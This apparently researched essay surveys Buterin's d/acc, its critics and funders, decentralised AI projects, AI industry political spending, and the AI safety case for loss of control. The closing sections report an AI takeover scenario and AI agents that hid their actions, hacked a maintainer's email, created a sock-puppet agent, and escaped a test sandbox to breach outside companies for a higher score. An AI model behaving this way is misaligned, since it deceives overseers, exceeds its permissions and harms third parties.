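In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, Buterin (2025) explained why he combines decentralisation, defence and acceleration by describing what goes wrong when one is missing. People who want decentralised acceleration but neglect defence may prevent one group from taking over, but attack remains easy, so a catastrophe could still happen, or a self-appointed protector could seize permanent control. He thinks many builders of decentralised AI make this mistake. People who want defence but don't mind central control overlook the danger from the central authority itself. His examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic, which he thinks may have started with government-funded research, and during which the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne. People who want decentralised defence without acceleration give up the benefits of new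 technology and fall behind anyone who cheats by not slowing down.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into "atoms" (physical) and "bits" (digital). Physical defence can be large-scale, against threats such as war and infrastructure breakdown, or microscopic, against disease. He divides digital defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where everyone agrees, such as somebody breaking into a wallet, and information defence covers cases where people often disagree, such as somebody posting a disputed claim.

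For large-scale defence, Buterin prioritises resilient infrastructure over missile shields. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts and initial radiation, so tools that let people live without long supply chains could save many lives, and they are of little use to an attacker. Solar panels with batteries, for example, keep a village's lights and pumps running when the grid fails, and no distant operator can cut them off. Buterin also praises Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Starlink is clearly defensive there, but it does much less for decentralisation because a single company runs it and can decide where it works.

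Clean indoor air is Buterin's best biological example. Filters remove airborne viruses, and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light, inactivates them. Either one protects everyone in the room, even from diseases nobody has identified yet, and a building's owner can install it without anyone's permission. He compares this to how 19th-century engineers defeated cholera by cleaning up the water supply.

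In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines how this might work in 2042. A dangerous new virus appears, and within a day people can update pocket air testers to detect it. About 60% of them wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Because air filters have already slowed the virus, this is enough to bring the number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak dies away in two months without compulsion. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is sound, because each layer of protection lowers transmission and several together can stop an epidemic that no single layer would.

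In cyber defence, Buterin emphasises zero-knowledge proofs. A website can use them to keep out bots without building a database of passports that a hacker might steal or a government might seize. A user's phone checks the digital signature that the government placed in the passport's chip, then sends the site a proof that the user is a unique citizen of some country. The proof reveals nothing else, including which citizen. This removes the need to trust the website, but not the need to trust the state, which still issues the passport. Zupass, an app that developers built at Zuzalu, used similar proofs for tickets and anonymous votes, first with hundreds of people and then with thousands at an Ethereum conference.

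Buterin's favourite information defence is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Its algorithm selects notes that people across the political spectrum rate as helpful, so one faction can't get a note shown through numbers alone, and no editor has to rule on what is true. X still owns the system and could switch it off. Buterin suggests building something similar into web browsers, where it would cover the whole internet.

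These examples meet the defensive standard more fully than the decentralised one. A company or government still has some control over several of them, as with most smart contracts, but the designs limit that control. For example, a state that issues passports has less power if it can't see where people use them.

### Survive and thrive

When Buterin returned to the subject in 2025, he thought his first essay had two unconnected halves, one about protecting people and the other about what they might do once they were safe. He connected them by adding a second axis to his chart, running from "survive" to "thrive", and argued that the same research often helps people do both.

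Solar power is useful in a blackout and also supplies cheap energy to a growing economy. Zero-knowledge proofs protect privacy, which can make patients more willing to share medical data that researchers need. Community Notes helps people reach a usable answer when they are trying to mislead each other, and pol.is, which uses a similar algorithm to find points of agreement in large groups, helps people who are already trying to cooperate. The most speculative example is medical. Some researchers suspect that Long COVID results from virus that lingers in the body, and there are signs that lingering viruses also contribute to Alzheimer's disease. If so, work on pandemics might also help with ageing.

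The second dimension also matters for practical reasons. A product that protects people only in an emergency is hard to sell beforehand, because most customers don't expect one. If the product also makes life better in ordinary times, customers will pay for it and it will be in place when the emergency comes.

Tools for improving people's lives can also have offensive uses. Buterin includes brain-computer interfaces on the "thrive" side, but he admits that they involve "literally reading and writing to people's minds", so he wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead their development rather than companies with secret designs.

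### What Buterin concedes about AI

Buterin sets AI apart from technologies that defenders can learn to handle, describing it as a new kind of mind that might overtake humans as the planet's dominant species. He argues that a superintelligence with nearly any goal would benefit from acquiring resources and removing threats to itself, and humans both occupy resources and pose a threat. A hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, whereas climate change or nuclear war would leave some. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average.

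This is in tension with his reasons for optimism. He observes that the next version of a technology often fixes a problem the previous one caused, as happened with air pollution. That pattern holds only if people survive to build the next version, as Yudkowsky objected on Bankless.

Buterin also wants more than human survival. When he asked people to name fiction about a future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels. Humans in the novels live in comfort among benevolent machines called Minds, but Buterin thinks they are pets. He expects any arrangement in which people give orders to much smarter machines to be unstable, and compares it to an eight-year-old legally owning an adult, who would soon persuade the child to set them free.

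He also does not think competition between many AIs would keep them all in check. Ethereum's developers have tried for years to prevent any single program from running most of the network. The share run by the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45% only because people worked at it. Among superintelligent AIs, the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead too fast for anyone to restore the balance.

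Buterin himself proposes that people grow together with the machines. Developers would start with AI tools that humans direct closely, as when an artist and an editing program take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would then tighten the connection, and eventually people might run their minds on computers. Keeping humans involved at every step would give the AI fewer chances to make large plans of its own. However, the later steps require technology that does not yet exist, and a company could build a superintelligence that acts alone before that technology is ready.

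In 2025 Buterin said the critique he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that d/acc would be fine if there were 50 years to spare, but that AI as capable as people might be three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, building good technologies would be too slow unless someone also slowed down the dangerous ones. Buterin accepted that his first essay had offered little beyond "vague appeals" on that point. His second essay proposes legal liability and, if that isn't enough, a way to pause industrial AI hardware.

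He regards both as temporary. He reasons that a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so any delay has to buy time for something more lasting, which is the role of the four defences. An AI might take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust each other, and cyber, biological and information defence each block one of these routes. An AI might find a fourth route, and there is a separate dispute, over the scenario *AI 2027*, about whether the defences would hold against a superintelligence at all. But the concession changes d/acc considerably. In 2023 it was mainly an alternative to restricting AI, and by 2025 Buterin was prepared to combine it with restrictions if the danger turned out to be near.

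### Between Andreessen and a pause

Buterin was responding partly to the investor Marc Andreessen, who had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" a month earlier. Andreessen trusted markets to advance technology and rejected the caution of people who, in his view, wanted the world to stay as it was. Buterin agreed with him about the benefits of technology, pointing to the enormous rise in life expectancy over the last century, which two world wars barely slowed, and to the people who die while regulators delay new drugs. He called d/acc a "subspecies" of effective accelerationism.

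Buterin and the accelerationists disagree over who chooses the direction of technology. Buterin does not believe that "maximize profit" will produce the right technologies on its own. Solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on the problem and governments to fund them. He was also uneasy about accelerationists' enthusiasm for weapons. American arms were helping Ukraine at the time, but favouring military technology in general requires trusting that the strongest country will nearly always be on the right side. Guillaume Verdon, who promoted e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, has debated these differences with him.

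Buterin argues that a general slowdown would postpone cures and economic growth, and that it would be unstable because whoever finds a plausible way to cheat gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked so far with nuclear weapons, but doesn't expect it to work forever. He also thinks a pause is a poor message for AI developers, who hear from the safety movement that they "should just stop" and from accelerationists that they are already heroes. d/acc gives them something useful and possibly profitable to build instead.

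His own evidence supports restrictions more than this suggests. He credits the recovery of the ozone layer to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were damaging it. That was intentional action, as he says, but it consisted of banning a technology. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, adds the examples of asbestos and the pesticide DDT, and observes that people are "actually quite good" at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones.

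In nine small polls, Buterin also asked whether people would rather have one group control advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by a decade for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. He wondered whether an outright ban on the most advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing rules that leave it to a few companies. Nielsen pointed out that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state money, so their dislike of centralised control is unsurprising. The polls are weak evidence about the general public, but they suggest that people in crypto might accept a halt if it applied to everybody.

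### Nielsen's objections

Nielsen, who works at McCaleb's Astera Institute, published his notes on the essay two days after it appeared. He admired it, and most of his criticism concerns what Buterin left out.

The largest gap in Buterin's case is that he says profit alone won't produce enough defensive technology but doesn't say how to change the market so that it will. Safety is often a public good. If a company makes the air in a station safer, every passenger benefits, including those who paid nothing. Nielsen's example is the COVID-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit, because other companies would then have a reason to prepare for the next pandemic. A carbon price creates a comparable incentive to protect the climate, but d/acc has no equivalent. Nielsen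 thinks Buterin is mostly appealing to developers' values.

Buterin's 2025 essay partly answers Nielsen, though it does not name him. Buterin argues that d/acc needs public funding that no central body controls, because a project that refuses to control its users also gives up many of the usual ways to make money from them. He recommends the funding formulas that Ethereum communities have been testing, along with a newer one called deep funding, in which human judges compare a small sample of projects and competing AI models extend their judgements to the rest. Donors could use these methods to divide money among projects, but the money would still have to come from somewhere, and Nielsen's vaccine example requires a very large amount.

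It is also hard to decide what counts as defence. Countries with nuclear weapons generally describe them as defensive, and a government can harm people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin anticipated this objection and replied that "freedom" also has unclear boundaries but remains a useful idea. That answers the objection to the principle, but investors and grantmakers have to decide about particular projects, many of which will be near the boundary.

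Nielsen also doubts that open tools give most people much control. In principle he can change his open-source web browser however he likes, but in practice he uses what its developers give him. Only a tiny fraction of people have the skill to modify such software, and fewer have the time. As people's lives depend more on technology, they also depend more on those who make it. On this view, d/acc would move power from governments and large companies to a wider group of programmers, and leave everyone else roughly where they were. A superintelligent assistant might rewrite the browser on request, but Nielsen expects that to help only somewhat, because specifying exactly what one wants also takes skill.

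The day after publishing, Nielsen added what he called his one major overall concern, that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. No defence would be adequate, so the only protection would be for nobody to learn the recipe. Nielsen thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist, but a good start that leaves the central problem unsolved if they do. Buterin's preference for open-source development makes the problem harder, because openness spreads knowledge and Nielsen's solution depends on people not having it. A partial answer is that nobody knows whether such recipes exist, and better air filters and safer computers would reduce the damage from many lesser dangers.

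### Who took it up

The investor Matt Clifford, who co-founded Entrepreneur First and helped to organise the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, brought the idea to start-ups. Entrepreneur First recruits individuals and helps them form companies. On 20 May 2024, *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a London programme starting that September. Each chosen company would receive $125,000 for an 8% stake and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later, the same terms as Entrepreneur First's other programmes. Advisers included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Microsoft offered cloud computing credits. 80,000 Hours advertised the programme at the start of its interview with Buterin.

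Clifford spelled the name "def/acc" and explained it only as defensive acceleration. He described a choice between blunting the spear, by banning or regulating a technology, and strengthening the shield. Decentralisation was not an entry requirement. He wanted founders to work on questions such as what tools governments will need against terrorists with powerful hacking abilities, and a company that answered this one might well increase the central power Buterin wants to limit. Although Clifford also asked for technology that preserves human agency, the version that appealed to investors was closer to ordinary differential development than to the politics Buterin had attached to the idea.

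BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, recorded Buterin's 2025 essay for its podcast of course resources. It describes d/acc as a "middle path between unchecked technical acceleration and authoritarian control". Newcomers to AI safety are therefore introduced to d/acc as a position within the field rather than an attack on it.

On 14 November 2024, Devcon, Ethereum's main developer conference, hosted a day of talks on d/acc. Devcon's announcement of the *d/acc Discovery Day* names Buterin and the investor Juan Benet among the organisers and lists topics from pandemic prevention to decentralised AI. Speakers included Jay Baxter of Community Notes. The economist Robin Hanson, who had answered Yudkowsky on Bankless, joined Buterin and Eli Dourado for the closing panel. Buterin was pleased that people from different fields seemed interested in one another's work, and he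 took this as evidence that d/acc had value as an idea. The event shows that d/acc can bring people together, which is easier than getting them to build things they would not have built anyway.

Gitcoin made the most ambitious attempt to turn d/acc into a funding programme. In *d/acc Market Map* (February 2026), its co-founder Kevin Owocki sorted existing projects by Buterin's two dimensions and found that digital tools such as cryptography were fairly mature, while physical ones such as local energy and biosecurity lagged. Much of what he listed, including the messaging app Signal, is older than d/acc, so the map mostly shows which existing projects fit the idea rather than what it has produced.

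Five weeks later Owocki (2026), in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, called d/acc "a banner without an army". Nobody had checked which projects were actually defensive and which were "acceleration wearing a defensive mask". He proposed three tests for each project: whether the product will work, whether it will still serve defence if it succeeds, and whether it can cover its costs. The second test addresses Nielsen's classification problem. For instance, a system that detects faked videos could help somebody make better fakes. Owocki would have experts judge each case, which is reasonable but gives them some of the discretion that d/acc is meant to reduce.

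Funding for d/acc was harder to find. In *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, Gitcoin's head of operations, Mathilda DV.eth (2026), proposed replacing the organisation's general grants programme with three to five d/acc campaigns, starting in May. Partners would at least match Gitcoin's contribution. One reader asked whether the plan meant only $150,000 for all the campaigns together. By comparison, Gitcoin spent $159,891 on running itself in the first three months of the year, according to MathildaDV (2026) in *Gitcoin DAO*.

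The same budget report still promised a d/acc launch in the second quarter, but it also announced a shift in focus to people whose livelihoods AI threatens. By July Gitcoin (2026) was planning a local platform to help professionals who had lost work to AI find jobs and mutual aid, starting with a pilot in one city. In October it was calling the project Techne.

The largest sums have come from Buterin. Owocki reports that two of Buterin's funds, Balvi and Kanro, have given out over $400 million for open-source biosecurity, pandemic prevention and clean indoor air. Balvi grew out of the same Shiba Inu windfall that paid for FLI's endowment, and it predates the term d/acc. It requires the projects it supports to be open source, so anyone can use or copy the results, but it depends on one donor for its money. Owocki warns against relying on one backer, because that recreates the kind of weakness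 d/acc is meant to remove.

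## Concentrated power as the main danger: decentralised AI builders and accelerationists

Many people in crypto share Buterin's distrust of central control but not his fear of superintelligence, so they see concentrated power as the main danger from AI. Builders of decentralised AI want to spread models, data and computing power across many owners, often using tokens as payment. Accelerationists trust competition to stop any one company from taking over.

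### The argument against a few owners

The crypto investor Qiao Wang said on a podcast in 2023, "You don't want these powerful models to be controlled by one central entity." According to Blockworks' *AI needs to be decentralized*, Wang believed OpenAI had weakened its models for customers while keeping the best one for itself, which let the company decide who got powerful AI. He also disliked how much ChatGPT's users reveal about themselves, and wanted people to run open models on their own devices.

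The Blockworks opinion piece *Big Tech can’t own AI’s future if we decentralize it first* adds that a company's good intentions may not last. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity, but later turned towards profit. In 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which had been working on how to control superintelligence. Smaller developers can't easily offer an alternative, because they rent computing power from giants such as Amazon and Google.

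Faster progress could make a leading company's position permanent. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that a small lead widens if AI improves faster than exponentially. If capability doubles every 12 months, a company six months ahead of its rival stays about 1.4 times as capable. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the same six-month lead starts smaller, at about 1.3 times, but grows to five times by the leader's fourth doubling. The lead grows this way only if the rival can't copy the leader's advances, and AI companies have often failed to prevent such copying.

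*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, raises a different worry, that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose help anyone seizing a country has always needed, and who can refuse to give it. A developer might also make a widely used system secretly loyal to one person. The paper was published by Forethought, which researches the risks of advanced AI, so this fear is not confined to crypto.

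Alignment does not remove the danger of concentrated power, because an AI that does exactly what its owner intends is more useful to a would-be dictator than one that misbehaves. But this argument depends on someone being able to control the AI, and if nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters much less how many companies own one.

### What decentralised AI projects mean by alignment

Decentralised AI projects disagree about whose intentions an aligned AI should follow.

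Nous Research, which publishes the Hermes family of open models, mostly thinks a model should do what its user asks. Its 2024 technical report on Hermes 3 calls the model "neutrally-aligned", which means it tries to follow instructions exactly and does not refuse them on moral grounds. For Hermes 4, in 2025, Nous wrote a test of requests that AI models commonly refuse, and gave credit for answering them. In a few categories, including suicide and self-harm, it gave credit for refusing instead.

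Sentient, whose founders include Sandeep Nailwal of the blockchain company Polygon, gives more weight to the model's builder. Its 2024 white paper proposes AI that is "open, monetizable, and loyal". Anyone could download such a model, but cryptographic or other technical locks would let its owner charge for each use and block uses the owner considers unethical. Sentient has also trained models called Dobby to favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency, a form of loyalty to a community's opinions. A user who wants something the owner has forbidden would consider a Hermes model better aligned than a Sentient one.

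Prime Intellect, which trains models on computers in several countries, treats safety largely as a question of ownership. When it launched its first large training run in 2024, it said it wanted artificial general intelligence to be open and transparent so that a few central organisations could not control it.

Bittensor pays people in its token, TAO, for supplying AI services. Its white paper describes a market in which AI systems rate one another and the highest-rated earn the most. It analyses collusion, in which participants give each other undeserved high ratings, and claims the system can resist colluders with up to half of the network's voting weight. This protects the payments, but a model that helps people make weapons could still earn high ratings unless the raters chose to mark it down.

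SingularityNET is different because its founder, Ben Goertzel, has argued about superintelligence for decades. He was once director of research at MIRI. In 2010 he rejected what he called MIRI's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI without a proven commitment to human welfare would almost certainly destroy humanity. He thought nobody had given a rigorous argument for it. Two years later he and Joel Pitt published *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, which recommends teaching AI systems ethics through experience and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. The paper also recommends building advanced AI sooner rather than later.

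Goertzel's safety plan is hard to carry out if the code is public, because someone else can run a copy and skip the slow stage. In 2024 SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and began merging their tokens. The alliance would struggle to make its members slow down, because they can leave easily, as Ocean did the following year.

These accounts mostly lack a way to intervene when a system turns out to be dangerous. Wang came close to the problem in 2023 when he pointed out that AI agents can use a blockchain without anyone's permission and hold ether, a form of money nobody can freeze. "I don't know what they're going to do with this type of capability," he said, and called the prospect "a little bit scary". The protections that blockchains give people against banks would also make it harder for people to stop an AI.

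### The debate between Buterin and Verdon

Guillaume Verdon, the best-known promoter of e/acc, is a physicist who worked at Google and now runs Extropic, which designs AI chips. He wrote as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. The movement's 2022 founding texts start with thermodynamics. Living things survive by capturing energy and using it up, and civilisations do the same on a larger scale, so e/acc sees the growth of intelligence as part of a process that physics favours. Its founders conclude that people should speed this process up and let markets guide it.

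That conclusion doesn't follow from the physics, because a system that uses more energy need not contain people or anything they value. E/acc's founders wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life, but Buterin does have that allegiance.

The two men debated on the a16z crypto podcast on 25 March 2026. a16z crypto's parent, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), rebroadcast the episode on 9 April. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, also took part, as did Shaw Walters, whose company Eliza Labs makes software for autonomous agents. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration.

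Buterin was willing to give up some speed for safety. According to a PANews summary relayed by Coinlive, he said that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable. He also objected to progress that leaves people behind, citing American cities where some residents build advanced technology and others are homeless. But he was not sure humanity could choose the eight-year path. In admitting this he conceded a good deal to Verdon, because knowing that slower would be safer doesn't help if nobody can slow AI down.

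Verdon and Buterin both dislike monopoly, and they discussed open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines. They disagree about how to prevent monopoly. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, an article on the debate, attributes to Verdon the view that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any designed safeguard could. Buterin wants people to build safeguards deliberately, as in d/acc.

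If AI progress speeds itself up, racing widens the leader's advantage over second place, which counts against Verdon's argument. Competition can still work if rivals catch up quickly, either by copying or because the leader hits some limit. The article cites the internet as a mixed precedent because it first spread control over information and then concentrated much of that control in a few platforms.

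They also discussed artificial life and whether crypto could be a "trust layer" between people and machines, a role that a16z crypto presents as a possibility. For example, an agent might lock up money in a smart contract and forfeit the money if it breaks an agreement. This would restrain an agent that needs the money but do little against one that could profit more by cheating.

### a16z's case against a pause

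a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) lists a related episode, *The Case Against an AI Pause*, that Lazzarin also recorded with Theo Jaffee. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, made much of the case in 2023, first in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* and then in the manifesto that Buterin answered.

Andreessen first argues that AI is not alive, so it has no wish to kill anybody. This does not answer Buterin's point that a system with nearly any goal would benefit from acquiring resources, even if it is neither alive nor malicious.

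He also argues that restrictions help the companies they are supposed to restrain. He borrows the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which Baptists campaigned for Prohibition because they sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, while bootleggers quietly welcomed it because it removed their legal competition. In AI, he says, the sincere campaigners are people who fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are large companies that want a licensing system too expensive for start-ups. This is his best argument, and it connects him to builders of decentralised AI. It applies to rules that exempt the leading companies, but not to a pause that stopped those companies first, because they would be hurt most.

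Another argument against a pause is that China would not stop, and would use its lead to spread authoritarian control. The strength of this argument depends on whether other countries would join a pause and whether anyone could check that they had.

Finally, the manifesto says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. This is plausible, but the number of deaths has an upper limit. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, a four-year delay would lead to about 240 million deaths, equal to 3% of the people now alive. If we count only people now alive, the delay would be worth it as long as it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than three percentage points. A 400-year delay would outlast everyone alive today, which may explain why Buterin accepts a four-year delay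 but rejects a 400-year one. An accelerationist can still reply that a delay would not lower the risk, or would raise it by letting less careful developers catch up.

### From Fairshake to the AI campaign funds

Accelerationists have also had political backing, some of which copies a method the crypto industry developed. Fairshake is a super PAC, a US campaign fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates. In 2024, crypto companies and investors used it to attack politicians who wanted stricter rules for their industry and to reward friendly ones in both parties. a16z was among its largest donors, and Schwartz (2024) reported in *Venture giant a16z ramps up political push* a further $25 million from the firm that May.

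Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman. All three lost. According to The Argument, this probably made many other candidates hesitant to propose rules for crypto.

In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, an AI counterpart modelled on the cryptocurrency group Fairshake. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, was also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake. Marc Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Other large donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. NOTUS reported that the group and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

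The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Fairshake but broke with it in 2024 over its advertisements against Brown. Sludge (2025) reported that he was nevertheless helping to fund Leading the Future a year later.

People who wanted stronger AI rules set up a rival network, Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June 2026 the funds on its side had spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million from the side that wanted more freedom for developers. Much of this went into one Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

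The November elections went badly for both the crypto and AI industries. The writer Molly White tracks their spending. White (2026), *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, puts it at $170.5 million for crypto funds and $79 million for AI funds, including both Leading the Future and Public First. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

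AI money did no better. Leading the Future made its largest bet on a close general election in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the spending on Graham at $4.8 million. AI funds had become cautious even before the vote. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

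These results do not prove that the money was useless. Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas that night, so many of the Republicans whom the industries backed would probably have lost anyway. By the same reasoning, Fairshake may have taken too much credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, when Donald Trump easily carried Ohio. The threat of spending can also influence politicians, even if the spending does not decide an election. The crypto industry had already won a law on stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady price. But its main goal in Congress, the broader Clarity Act, fell far short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate in the autumn of 2026, as described in White (2026), *Issue 110*. The election had not yet taken place, so politicians still had reason to fear Fairshake.

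Crypto wealth has gone to both sides of the AI dispute. Chris Larsen, who made his fortune from the payments company Ripple, funded You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused on AI regulation. It spent $977,000 helping Manny Rutinel in a Colorado primary, and he went on to win the seat. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the result as a win for the AI safety side.

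### Do tokens and open markets spread power?

Concentrated control of AI is a real danger, but issuing a token does not necessarily reduce it. Many blockchain projects weight votes by token holdings, so a rich company can buy influence over the system that is supposed to limit its power. In *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun found that stakes and rewards on Bittensor were considerably concentrated, though they work for Flock.io, another decentralised AI project.

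Hardware is harder to decentralise because the most capable models need very large numbers of advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures. A network can let thousands of people rent out their graphics cards and still depend on both companies. If data centres are cheaper and faster than the network, customers in an open market will move back to Amazon and Google without anybody planning it.

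Many of the people who warn about concentration would profit from the remedy they propose. Token holders gain when demand for a decentralised network rises, and Verdon sells chips. a16z invests in both AI companies and crypto projects, and states in its disclosures that with tokens it is "acting in its own financial interest". Public First's supporters have interests too. One of them, Anthropic, could benefit from rules that its competitors find harder to follow.

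This is a reason to check the evidence, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong. The Blockworks opinion piece credits Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for decentralised computing, with the claim that "grassroots developers" would spend over $679 billion on cloud computing in 2024. The research firm Gartner had forecast the same sum for all public cloud spending worldwide, including by the largest companies. The piece also says, without giving a source, that Akash is roughly 80% cheaper than centralised providers.

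Open weights protect users more directly than tokens do. Once people have downloaded a model, the company cannot take it back, and they can keep using it without winning a vote. But the company can decide not to release the next one. Wang accepted that ordinary hardware could not match OpenAI's for training, and suggested that decentralised networks train smaller models or adapt large ones. To adapt large models, the networks would still need someone with a data centre to keep releasing them.

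## Loss of control as the main danger: the mainstream AI safety agenda

Mainstream AI safety researchers worry more about whether anyone can control the most capable AI than about who owns it. People could lose control to a superintelligence that pursues goals nobody intended, whether one company or a thousand volunteers built it. Many of these researchers therefore want few developers and strict limits, which is nearly the opposite of what builders of decentralised AI want.

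### How people could lose control

MIRI set out the argument in *The problem*, posted on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. The argument begins with an AI that can do most of what people can. Because such a system runs on computers, it can work faster than a person, and its developers can copy and upgrade it. MIRI therefore expects superintelligence to follow quickly.

MIRI also expects a superintelligence to be goal-oriented, meaning that it would keep steering towards a particular outcome and find another route when something blocked it. This doesn't require feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish behaves this way, and it protects its queen because that helps it win. Companies want AI agents that are just as persistent on long projects, and they train for it. Lawfare quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that a mind that is "being trained to succeed" is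 also "being trained to want".

Yudkowsky argued on Bankless that developers can't choose which goals a system ends up with, and MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* compares trained models to black boxes. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. MIRI thinks most goals a superintelligence might have would be incompatible with human life, so not knowing which one it has is no reason to think human survival is as likely as extinction.

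This is the most disputed step, because training favours goals that lead to behaviour people like, rather than picking a goal at random. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an example much like Yudkowsky's earlier one about condoms. A taste for energy-rich food once helped people survive, but it led their descendants to eat ice cream and Doritos. A small gap between what training rewards and what a mind ends up wanting can widen when the mind becomes powerful. The analogy shows that this can happen but not that it must, since developers can test and retrain a system in ways that natural selection could not.

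The developers then come to trust the system. A capable AI that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because its developers would otherwise retrain it. As a system becomes more capable, good test results therefore become weaker evidence about its goals. The developers let it write code and run experiments, and by the time it acts against human interests, it may have enough access that nobody can stop it.

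MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. Assigning a moderate probability to each step in the argument gives a much lower number, but even a few per cent chance of everyone dying would be an extraordinary risk to take.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would develop relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. His alarm is therefore more surprising than Yudkowsky's.

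In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series organised by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

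Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Together, the full-speed figures imply that a superintelligence built that soon would have at least a 30% chance of taking over. These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

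Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises how Christiano thinks humans might lose control of AI. In this scenario, a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the US government.

Two incidents from 2026 resemble the early part of this story. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) retells one that Christiano described in Toronto. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and hacked the maintainer's email. It also created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request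 was reasonable.

OpenAI disclosed the other incident on 21 July. Its agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

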